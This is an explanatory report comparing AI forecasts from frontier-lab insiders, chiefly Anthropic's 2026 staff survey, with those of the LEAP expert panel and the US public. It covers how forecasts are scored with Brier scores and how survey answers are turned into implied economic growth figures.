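# What AI developers expect of AI, how outside forecasts differ, and how insiders' predictions have turned out

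## Who is forecasting, what they forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and how that use will change jobs, output and society. Some of the best-known forecasts come from the companies that build the systems. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Economists, professional forecasters and the public mostly expect slower change. Anyone planning around AI, such as a finance minister or a student choosing a degree, needs some idea of whom to believe. That depends on whether people inside the AI companies expect something different from people outside, and whether insiders' past predictions were right.

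How much insiders and outsiders disagree is a separate question from how accurate either group is. When their expectations differ widely, the insiders could be right, the outsiders could be right, or both could be badly off.

### Insiders and outsiders

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. An insider is anyone who works at a frontier lab when they make a prediction, from a new engineer to the chief executive. An outside forecast is a prediction by anyone else.

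Employment is a sensible way to separate insiders from outsiders because lab staff use models before the public does and watch their own jobs change as the models improve. Anthropic (2026) emphasized this access in the research agenda for its in-house institute, writing that it could already see early evidence of radical change in jobs like software engineering. Lab staff also receive a salary and often shares, so they have a financial stake in what they report.

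Outside forecasters have different backgrounds. Members of the public know AI mainly from using it or reading about it. Academic AI researchers understand the technology but seldom see unreleased models. Economists study how technologies spread through firms and labour markets. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count someone as a superforecaster if they finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or were a top performer on the public site Good Judgment Open.

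The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. According to the institute's summary, *Introducing LEAP*, the experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

LEAP also has some borderline cases. Of its 76 industry experts, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. These 20 are insiders, or nearly so (Nvidia is chiefly a chip maker), and make up roughly 6% of a panel that is usually treated as "outside experts." The other 56 work elsewhere, so the institute's comparisons of "industry professionals" with economists do not compare insiders with outsiders and are a poor guide to what lab staff think.

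People who have left a lab are harder to classify. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and has since published widely read forecasts of rapid AI progress. The definition above counts these as outside forecasts, even though Kokotajlo had years of inside knowledge. The rule looks arbitrary when someone resigned only last month and more reasonable after three years, but it has the advantage that anyone can check whether a forecaster meets it.

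### Capability, adoption and impact

"By 2028 AI will be able to draft a commercial contract as well as a junior lawyer can" is a capability forecast. It concerns what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. "By 2028 most large law firms will use AI to draft their contracts" is an adoption forecast. "By 2028 most large law firms will hire fewer junior lawyers because they use AI to draft contracts" is an impact forecast.

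A forecaster can correctly predict that AI will draft contracts well but wrongly predict that law firms will hire fewer juniors as a result. Suppose the AI drafts well and firms buy it. Contracts become cheaper, so clients order more of them, and insurers insist that a person check each one. The partners also notice that someone will have to replace them in twenty years, and that people learn to judge contracts by drafting them. Junior hiring holds steady, although the capability forecast was correct. Anthropic's agenda lists as an open question how anyone will become an expert if AI absorbs the work of paralegals and junior analysts. Conversely, a recession could cut junior hiring while the software is still poor, and the impact forecast would look right although AI had nothing to do with it. Scoring an impact forecast therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened without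 AI, which nobody observes directly.

Each further step also lowers the probability of the whole forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will draft well enough, a 60% chance that most firms adopt it if it does, and a 50% chance that adoption cuts junior hiring. The chance that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. A forecaster can therefore be nearly certain about the technology and still think the job losses probably won't happen.

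In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects things like productivity and labour markets. They note that AI researchers typically forecast the capability, while economists forecast the economic effects. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 "may both be correct".

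The length of time between these stages is disputed. Productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after American factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will hold for AI. Fast sign-ups are evidence of adoption, but they provide little evidence about how soon an organisation such as a law firm will reorganise itself around the tool.

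Two forecasters may also seem to disagree because they answered differently worded questions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor", though most people would take the two phrases to describe nearly the same world. Careful wording does not remove all disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

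### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

Resolution means deciding whether a forecast came true, using a rule that the parties fixed in advance. A good rule names a date and a source. For one LEAP question, panelists predicted what figure Our World in Data, a statistics website, would report for global private investment in AI by 2030. Because the question names its source, nobody will need to argue later about what counts as investment.

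Amodei's sentence about "almost all humans at almost all things" has no such rule, so it is unclear whether driving a van counts as one of the things, or who does the comparing. The LEAP team had this difficulty when it compared one of its own questions with a related prediction by Amodei about AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners, and it conceded that the implications were "somewhat unclear".

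Most careful forecasters state probabilities, and a single event can't show that a probability between 0 and 100% was simply right or wrong. One way to judge a set of forecasts is by calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "70%" for fifty events and about 35 of them occur, those forecasts are well calibrated. Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

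The Brier score also takes account of how far a forecaster dares to move away from the safe answer. For a single event it is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, are asked whether at least half of the hundred largest US law firms will use AI to draft contracts by the end of 2028. Ruth gives a probability of 90% and Omar gives 60%.

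| Forecaster | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth (90%) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| Omar (60%) | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ruth does very well if the firms adopt the software and very badly if they don't. The squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it also rewards forecasters for announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating for effect makes the expected score worse.

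A single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose the true chance was 60%, so that Omar was exactly right and Ruth was overconfident. Ruth still gets the better score six times out of ten, because the event happens six times out of ten. Over ten independent questions of the same kind, she would come out ahead about one time in six. Over a hundred, the chance falls below one in a thousand. This fits the experience of people who run forecasting tournaments. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) speak of needing 100 or more questions that resolve soon to get sufficiently reliable scores. AI forecasts probably need even more questions, because their outcomes are not independent. A single year of unusually fast progress can push dozens of them the same way and improve the scores of everyone who happened to be bullish.

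A forecaster's scored record is useful if it covers enough questions. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu used two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament to study how to identify skilled forecasters. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, they describe a growing body of research in which accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. It is less clear how well accuracy on elections and border disputes carries over to a technology without much precedent. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record on the arrival of AGI, and that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about transformative events.

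### A share of people is not a probability

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2026 survey, 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These percentages are shares of people, but readers easily mistake them for probabilities. The first figure does not mean that staff give such a discovery a 91% chance.

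The share of a group that expects the discovery can differ greatly from the average probability the whole group gives it. Suppose that "expect" means "think more likely than not", and that everyone is fairly unsure, so those who expect the discovery give it a 60% chance and everyone else gives it 40%. The average probability is then about 58% among staff and 48% among the public, a gap of ten points, although the gap between the shares is 52 points. If the shares were the same but everyone was very sure, with believers at 95% and the rest at 5%, the averages would be about 87% and 40%, and the gap would be nearly as wide as the one between the shares.

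Nobody can compute a Brier score from "91% of staff expect it", because we don't know how confident each person was. If the discovery comes, we will know only that 91% of the staff were right.

Other researchers have asked each person for a probability. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey of AI experts, Müller and Bostrom (2016) had respondents choose a figure from a menu in steps of 1%. Assuming machines had reached roughly human-level ability, respondents estimated the chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within two years. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19%, because a minority of high answers pulled the mean up. For within thirty years, the median was 75% and the mean was 62%. So even when respondents give probabilities, 10% and 19% can both be fair summaries of the same replies.

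LEAP's first report mistakenly gave the average expert's chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute had described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario and asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post by a reader, correctly objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. It gave the example of a candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote but may have a 90% chance of victory. The institute reworded its report within weeks. The corrected summary still contains two figures of 23%, neither of which is a probability. One is this predicted vote share, and the other is the share of experts who think AI will have mastered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics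 problems, by the end of 2030.

### Remembered predictions and fixed lists

Much of the evidence on insiders consists of remembered statements, which are weaker evidence than they seem because people choose which ones to repeat. If a lab leader makes twenty predictions and gets ten right, an admirer can quote three hits and a critic can quote three misses. Both sets of quotations would be accurate, but neither would show that the leader did about as well as a coin flip.

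The more people make predictions, the more of them will be right by luck. If two hundred people each make a bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about ten will be right. Journalists will interview those ten, and most of the other 190 predictions will be forgotten. A famous person's spectacular failure can also be remembered, so this bias can make forecasters look better or worse than they are, depending on who remembers.

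Fixing a list of questions before the outcomes are known avoids this, because the list then includes the questions forecasters get wrong as well as those they get right. That was part of the reason for LEAP. Murphy and colleagues complain that public debates about AI are full of bold claims but rarely produce precise, falsifiable forecasts. LEAP's panelists answer set questions, which the institute can score whether or not the answers are memorable.

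A fixed list of questions has its own biases, because whoever chooses the questions will tend to pick things that are easy to measure. The LEAP team reduces this problem a little by sometimes asking panelists an open question first, for example about the cognitive limitations of AI, and basing the next round's question on the most common replies.

The larger difficulty in scoring insiders is that few of them have answered a fixed list of questions. *Introducing LEAP* compares its panel's median forecasts with remarks by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the two differ sharply. But the panelists answered set questions, while the remarks come from interviews, posts and other public statements. The institute also picked the remarks as examples of aggressive predictions. A fairer test scores every dated prediction in one document or from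 one period, including the unremarkable ones.

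## The same questions put to Anthropic staff and to US adults

In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its own staff and a large sample of US adults, asking both groups mostly the same questions. Sacher and colleagues published the results in October. The survey is the most direct comparison available between people inside a frontier lab and the public. It also covers ordinary employees, who have less reason to say something quotable than a chief executive giving an interview.

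Economists disagree greatly about how AI will affect growth. Sacher and colleagues wanted to know whether they disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how fast its abilities will spread through workplaces. So they asked separately which tasks AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, whether it will work alone or alongside a person, how much time it will save, and how long workers who lose their jobs to AI will take to find new ones.

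### How Anthropic ran the two surveys

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public online between 11 and 23 August. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the report and its appendix, describes the procedure. Morning Consult drew a fresh sample on each of eight days and collected 16,395 completed questionnaires. Dropping repeat respondents left 10,980 adults. The researchers then weighted the answers by age and sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income, so that groups with too few respondents counted for more.

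Anthropic polled its staff internally from 9 to 12 August. It received 1,334 replies from all departments and did not weight them. All the staff answered about 2030, whereas half of the US adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030. Many of the comparisons for 2030 therefore rest on roughly 5,500 adults, which is enough to keep random error to a point or two. A larger concern is that Morning Consult's online panel consists of people who signed themselves up, and it leaves out adults who don't use the internet. Sacher and colleagues acknowledge that weighting may not correct for this. Two people of the same age, income and education can differ a lot in how much time they spend online, and probably also in how much they have used AI.

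The US adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those replies out of the percentages. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Among those counted, 39% of adults and 91% of staff expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If 21% of adults had answered "don't know" to that question, only 31% of all the adults asked would have said yes. If all of those undecided adults had said yes instead, the share would be 52%. Both figures are far below 91%, so the missing answers can't explain the gap, but they do make the public's 39% less certain.

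### What AI can do now, and what it will do by 2030

The capability questions covered eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that Anthropic released in September, gives the public's answers for four of the eight.

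| Task | AI can already do it | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Building and maintaining a software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Running a small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Making a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

Staff and the public largely agree on what AI can already do, which is a little surprising given that staff have early access to new models. They differ more about the next few years, when staff expect AI to be able to do more, and sooner. The public also expects progress, and the share who think AI will be able to build and maintain a software product by 2030 is more than double the share who think it already can.

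Of the 61% of adults who do not expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, about a third expect one later and about two thirds think it will never happen. People who answer "never" differ from the typical Anthropic employee over what a machine can be, not just over timing, and another two years of fast progress on software may not change their minds.

The wording of the Nobel question is probably a problem too. Respondents judged whether AI could perform "as well as a skilled professional", a standard that suits emails better than discoveries most skilled scientists never make. It is also unclear how much of the work AI would have to do. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to two Google DeepMind researchers for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A well-informed person could therefore answer "already" because AI has helped with such a discovery, while another could answer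 "never" because they think no machine will choose the problem, do the work and understand the result unaided. If the 12% who said "already" meant only that AI has helped, and we exclude them, about 31% of the remaining respondents expect the discovery by 2030 (27 of 88 percentage points).

The question about Nobel-standard discoveries also had no rule for settling it. Nobel committees often wait decades, so the prizes awarded by 2030 won't show who was right, and somebody will have to judge whether a given discovery meets that standard. The software and online-business questions would be easier to settle.

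### Their own jobs

The gap is nearly as wide when people make predictions about their own work, which they know well. According to Park, employed US adults expect, on average, that by 2030 AI will be able to do the work that fills 28% of their working hours, while Anthropic staff expect 75%. Over half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

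These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the respondents' own jobs, but some press coverage presented them as forecasts of replacement. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's article, opened with the claim that Anthropic staff generally believe AI will replace most of their work. An engineer who expects AI to be able to do 80% of today's tasks may well expect to be busy with other tasks in 2030. Park also notes that Sacher and colleagues repeatedly warn against reading the staff's answers as company plans.

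Part of the gap must come from the kind of work people do. Nearly everyone at Anthropic works at a computer, whereas the US workforce includes roofers, cooks and care assistants. But by a rough calculation, differences in occupation account for at most 17 of the 47 points, assuming that the workers in the sample have roughly the national mix of jobs. In the official figures that Korinek and colleagues use, 62.4% of US workers are in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. If every other worker answered 0%, the cognitive workers would have to average about 45% to bring the overall mean to 28%, and that is still 30 points below the figure for Anthropic's staff. Education, age and enthusiasm for technology may account for some of the rest.

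Anthropic has also surveyed people outside the company who use its AI model, Claude. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers the answers of roughly 9,700 of them. The headline slightly overstates the result. About 33% said AI could handle between 30% and 60% of their tasks, 14% said between 60% and 90%, and around 4% said Claude could already do their entire job, so about half put the figure at 30% or more. Even so, the typical Claude user thinks AI can already do about as much of their job as the average US worker expects it to do in 2030. Claude users have chosen the product and mostly have jobs it suits, so they are no more typical of the public than the staff are. But their answers suggest that people outside frontier labs can also expect much more from AI than the average worker does.

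### How much time AI saves

Respondents also compared how long a task that suits AI takes with and without it. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff.

The public's figure covers only people who use AI at work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of 38,375 adults in summer 2026, found that 55% of US workers do not use AI regularly. If the users in both surveys are alike, only about 12% of all US workers see AI cutting suitable tasks to a quarter of the time they used to take.

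Expectations vary widely among US adults as a whole. Korinek and colleagues found that about 30% expect AI to save no time, even on a task suited to it, while 49% expect it to cut the time by at least half. The median answer is a saving of about a third.

Time saved matters more for the economic forecasts than a Nobel-level discovery does. People can also check it now, because it concerns tasks they have already done. Their estimates can still be wrong, since workers can misjudge how long a task took and people who like a tool may overestimate the time it saves.

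### Why both groups expect unemployment

Sacher and colleagues also asked both groups about future unemployment. In each group, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in both.

Most of the Anthropic staff said AI could do a large share of their own work, while most of the US workers gave a smaller share. In both groups, people who gave a larger share also tended to expect higher unemployment. The difference in expected unemployment between people who said 30% and people who said 60% was about the same among US workers as among Anthropic staff.

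The researchers conclude from this that staff and the public differ mainly in how much they expect AI to do, and do not seem to hold different theories of the labour market. They attribute the difference in expectations to different experience of AI's capabilities. On that reading, if a sceptical office worker came to expect as much of AI as an Anthropic engineer does, the worker's unemployment forecast would move towards the engineer's.

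I̶t is a reasonable interpretation, but the data allow others.

People differ in how dramatic they expect AI's effects to be in general, and someone who is gloomy about AI may give high answers to both questions without basing one on the other. The two groups also overlap little at the top of the scale, where most of the staff answered. If about 5,500 adults answered about 2030 and not all of them have jobs, fewer than 275 can have said, as most of the staff did, that AI will be able to do 80% or more of their work.

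Both groups seem to reason that if AI can do a job, the person doing it is at risk. This shared theory could also be wrong, because it leaves out the speed of adoption and the new demand that cheaper work may create. If adoption is slow or demand grows enough, both groups will have overestimated unemployment, the staff by more than the public.

Polling unrelated to Anthropic also shows public worry about jobs. In October 2026 the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience surveyed over 7,300 US adults. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that people expect AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs. Overall sentiment towards AI was slightly negative, at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100.

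### Turning the answers into economic growth

Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the person's implied growth, a rate of economic growth that no respondent stated directly. Park reports that the median for 2030 was 5.4% a year among US adults and 17.1% among staff. The US economy grew by 4.7% in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. At 17.1% a year, it would double in size about every four years.

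Korinek and colleagues model the economy as a huge collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a house. In their model, AI affects only the tasks done in cognitive occupations. Each of the five survey answers becomes a number in the model.

The first is capability. The researchers take the share of the eight tasks that a respondent expects AI to do by 2030 and multiply it by 0.95, because they count all eight tasks together as 95% of cognitive work. They then multiply by 62.4%, the share of workers in cognitive jobs. The median adult expects AI to do six of the eight tasks, which implies that AI could affect about 44% of all work in the economy (6/8 × 0.95 × 0.624).

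Respondents also estimated adoption. Of the work tasks AI can do, the median adult expected people to actually use it for 40%. Multiplying 0.44 by 0.40 gives about 0.18, so AI would be involved in about 18% of all work. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says AI won't have an economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it".

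The model measures time saved as the natural logarithm of the speed-up. If a job used to take 60 minutes and now takes 40, the value is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If it now takes 15 minutes, the value is ln(60/15), or about 1.39.

Respondents also judged whether AI would do each of five tasks alone or with a person, which the researchers call autonomy. Autonomy determines how much of the work passes from people to machines, but not how much cheaper the work becomes. With more automation, firms want more computers and other capital, and owners of capital receive a larger share of national income.

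The last answer concerns re-employment. The pollsters told respondents that a job search normally takes about three months, then asked how long the search would last in 2030 for a worker who had lost a job to AI and had to change occupation. The median adult said about eight months. The researchers therefore reduce the model's measure of how easily people change occupation to three eighths of its normal value. This mainly affects the model's unemployment results.

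For everything else, Korinek and colleagues use values from the middle of three scenarios they had built. They therefore assume that people get one new task for every four that AI automates, even when a respondent is sure that AI will create no new work for people. The table compares the median adult's answers with the three scenarios, to which the researchers assign no probabilities.

| | Median US adult | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
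|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect in 2030 | 44% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Time saved (logarithm of the speed-up) | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 47% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth | 5.4% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The median employee's implied growth of 17.1% is higher than in the scenario that Anthropic's own economists called "extreme". Unemployment reaches 11.9% in that scenario, compared with 4.6% in the "substantial" scenario. The public's growth figure of 5.4% is much lower than the staff's, but it would still be a boom by recent American standards.

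### A simplified example

The full model has dozens of equations, but its core is a single multiplication. The gain in the economy's productivity is approximately

0.6 × capability × adoption × time saved

where 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. The example below is simplified. It follows only this productivity gain, and leaves out investment, unemployment and the difference between automating a task and helping a worker with it.

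Lena is a hypothetical respondent whose answers are close to the median adult's. She expects AI to do six of the eight tasks, people to use it for 40% of what it can do, and a 60-minute job to take 40 minutes with it. Her answers imply a productivity gain by 2030 of 0.6 × 0.44 × 0.40 × 0.41, or about 4.3%. We can then change one of her answers at a time and keep the others the same.

| Change to Lena's answers | Productivity gain by 2030 |
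|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| AI can do all eight tasks, not six | 5.8% |
| People use AI for 80% of what it can do, not 40% | 8.7% |
| A 60-minute job takes 15 minutes, not 40 | 14.8% |

The change in time saved has by far the largest effect. Lena already expects AI to do six of the eight tasks, so expecting it to do all eight raises the result by only a third. Cutting the time per task from 40 minutes to 15 more than triples it. The 15-minute figure fits what most staff believe, since 59% say that a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less.

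When Sacher and colleagues broke down the real gap between 5.4% and 17.1%, they likewise found that beliefs about time saved contribute more than any other answer. The widely quoted Nobel question contributes little because it is just one of the eight tasks. Changing only that answer from "never" to "by 2030" adds about seven percentage points to the share of work that AI can affect.

This makes it hard to treat the 17.1% as an insider's view of future AI. That figure depends heavily on how much time people think AI saves on a suitable task, and the evidence on that is mixed. Korinek and colleagues assume a current gain of between 0.30 and 0.45, based on field trials and data from leading firms, which is close to the median adult's answer of 0.44. They also cite an estimate of 1.6 from conversations with Claude, which is close to the staff's answer. In effect, the growth gap is largely a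 disagreement about which of these gains ordinary workplaces will see in 2030.

### What the growth figures leave out

The model adds investment to get from Lena's productivity gain to GDP growth. When AI makes machines more useful, firms buy more of them, and output rises by more than productivity does. In the substantial scenario, productivity ends up 3.1% higher than it would be without AI, and GDP 8.3% higher.

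The resulting growth rate covers only the twelve months up to January 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that capability and adoption follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly from their mid-2026 levels and then steepen. With the median adult's answers, the share of work involving AI goes from about 10% to about 18% in the last year alone, so growth is much higher in that year than in the years before it. In the extreme scenario, growth is 15.4% in the final year but averages under 7% a year between 2024 and 2030. The staff's 17.1% is also a rate for the final year only, and doesn't mean that they expect the economy to grow by 17% every year from now on.

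The model may also understate the growth that some staff expect. A person who expects AI to make Nobel-level discoveries may expect science to speed up, and the economy with it. Korinek and colleagues include a channel for new ideas, but it adds very little by 2030 because they assume that physical work such as running experiments limits the pace of research. They also leave out rapid advances in robotics, and they say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. But they also leave out recessions, financial crises and the possibility that laid-off workers spend less and reduce demand, any of which could slow growth.

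A simpler reason for caution is that people don't necessarily believe what follows from their answers. Lena might say that people will use AI for 40% of what it can do, and also that the economy will grow by its usual 2%. Multiplying the answers makes this worse, because small overestimates compound. If staff overestimate capability, adoption and time saved by 30% each, the product is about 2.2 times the correct figure.

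The calculation also excludes many respondents. Only 3,259 of the roughly 5,500 adults who answered about 2030 (about 59%) gave every answer it needed, compared with 1,093 of 1,334 staff (82%). It leaves out adults who said "don't know" to even one required question, so the median of 5.4% describes only adults with an opinion on all of those questions.

US adults disagree so widely about how much time AI saves that a single median describes them poorly. A quarter gave answers equivalent to a logarithm of 0.09 or less, meaning that AI barely helps. Another quarter gave answers of 1.02 or more, meaning that a suitable task takes about a third of the time with AI. This upper group is well above the extreme scenario's 0.80. Many US adults therefore have expectations about time saved similar to those of Anthropic staff.

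### The September repeat and the website quiz

Morning Consult put the same questions to a second sample, of 7,613 US adults, between 17 and 24 September. Park reports a median implied growth of 5.6%, almost the same as in August. The largest change was on the Nobel question, where the share expecting such a discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. That is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Opinion may have shifted, or the second sample may have included slightly different kinds of people. The similar growth figures show that August's result wasn't a fluke of one sample, but both samples could share a bias, since the same firm collected them using the same method.

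Anthropic also collected answers through *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive page on its website where people enter their own predictions about AI and see the economy those predictions imply. In the 48 hours after the page went up on 9 September, 23,075 people from 146 countries took a shortened version of the survey. That is more than twice the size of the August sample of adults, but it is much weaker evidence about public opinion because the visitors all came to an AI company's page about the economics of AI, and many presumably work with the technology or follow it closely.

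The staff survey has a similar problem, which a larger sample would not fix. It covers one company, and people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply for a job there. The employees also knew that their employer was asking. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable survey, so it is unclear whether 91% and 17.1% are typical of frontier labs or specific to Anthropic.

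## What outside experts, professional forecasters and economists expect

Most outside forecasters expect AI to improve greatly and spread through American workplaces by 2030, but they don't expect it to change economic growth or employment much by then. The most detailed evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, and from a separate study in which economists forecast growth and employment.

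### How LEAP collects its forecasts

LEAP's panelists answer a new set of questions every month. Each question comes with background information, past figures where they exist, and the rule for settling it. For quantities, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, panelists give a median, which they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. They also give a 25th and a 75th percentile, which show how unsure they are. Someone whose 25th percentile is 9% thinks there is a 75% chance that the true figure will be at least 9%. Panelists also write down their reasons.

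Murphy and colleagues pay panelists partly for accuracy, using scoring rules of the same kind as the Brier score. But this can't have much effect on answers to questions about 2040, because nobody will be able to check them for many years. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

The panel may be missing some of the people who expect the fastest progress. LEAP's recruitment lists included 1,640 people from the AI industry, and 57 of them (3.5%) completed a survey. The completion rate was about 8.5% among computer scientists and economists and 11% among policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues weighted the replies to match the makeup of the original lists, which barely changed the main results. But weighting can't correct for differences in belief unrelated to age or seniority. If engineers who expect human-level AI within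 two years are too busy for monthly surveys, the panel will make the industry's forecasts look more cautious than they are.

Murphy and colleagues also found that the four kinds of expert (industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers) gave similar forecasts, with differences that were rarely statistically significant. However, only 20 panelists came from the leading AI companies, too few to tell whether lab staff's forecasts differ from academics'.

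### What the panel expects by 2030 and 2040

In the 2025 surveys, the median expert forecast that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. Experts expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030 and 12% by 2040, up from about 1%. They expected driverless cars to provide a fifth of ride-hailing trips by 2030. The median expert forecast that 15% of adults would use AI every day for companionship or emotional support in 2030 and 30% in 2040, up from 6%.

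The public expected slower change on most questions. Its median forecast for AI-assisted working hours in 2030 was 10%.

Both groups might have given higher answers if they had seen better data. The survey gave them an estimate that AI was assisting with 2% of working hours, but the researchers behind that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who expected use to grow ninefold would have answered 18% from the old figure and 37% from the new one.

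The experts also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them said that drugs AI helped to discover will bring in more than half of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter said less than 10%. Across all questions of this type, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

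Murphy and colleagues write that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts "fall far short of the warnings from AI lab leaders" about imminent superintelligence. This is a fair description of the panel's views on AI's abilities, but it fits the adoption forecasts less well because the leaders were warning about what AI will be able to do, not how widely people will use it.

Outside forecasters have since come to expect more of AI. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'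 from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed (7.18 to 7.25). In 2026 experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

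### When AI might outperform professionals at all desk work

In spring 2026 the institute also asked about artificial general intelligence, using an unusually strict definition. To qualify, a commercially available AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

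Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when they expect this to happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 0.8, the estimated chance that AGI arrives this century, gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An expert with these views therefore thinks AGI will probably not arrive by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

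The word "every" also makes the date later. If AI outperformed the best accountants, programmers and lawyers in 2032, but not the best psychotherapists, AGI would not have arrived by this definition, although most people would say office work had changed completely. So a panelist can expect AGI in 2050 but expect AI to do most desk work long before then.

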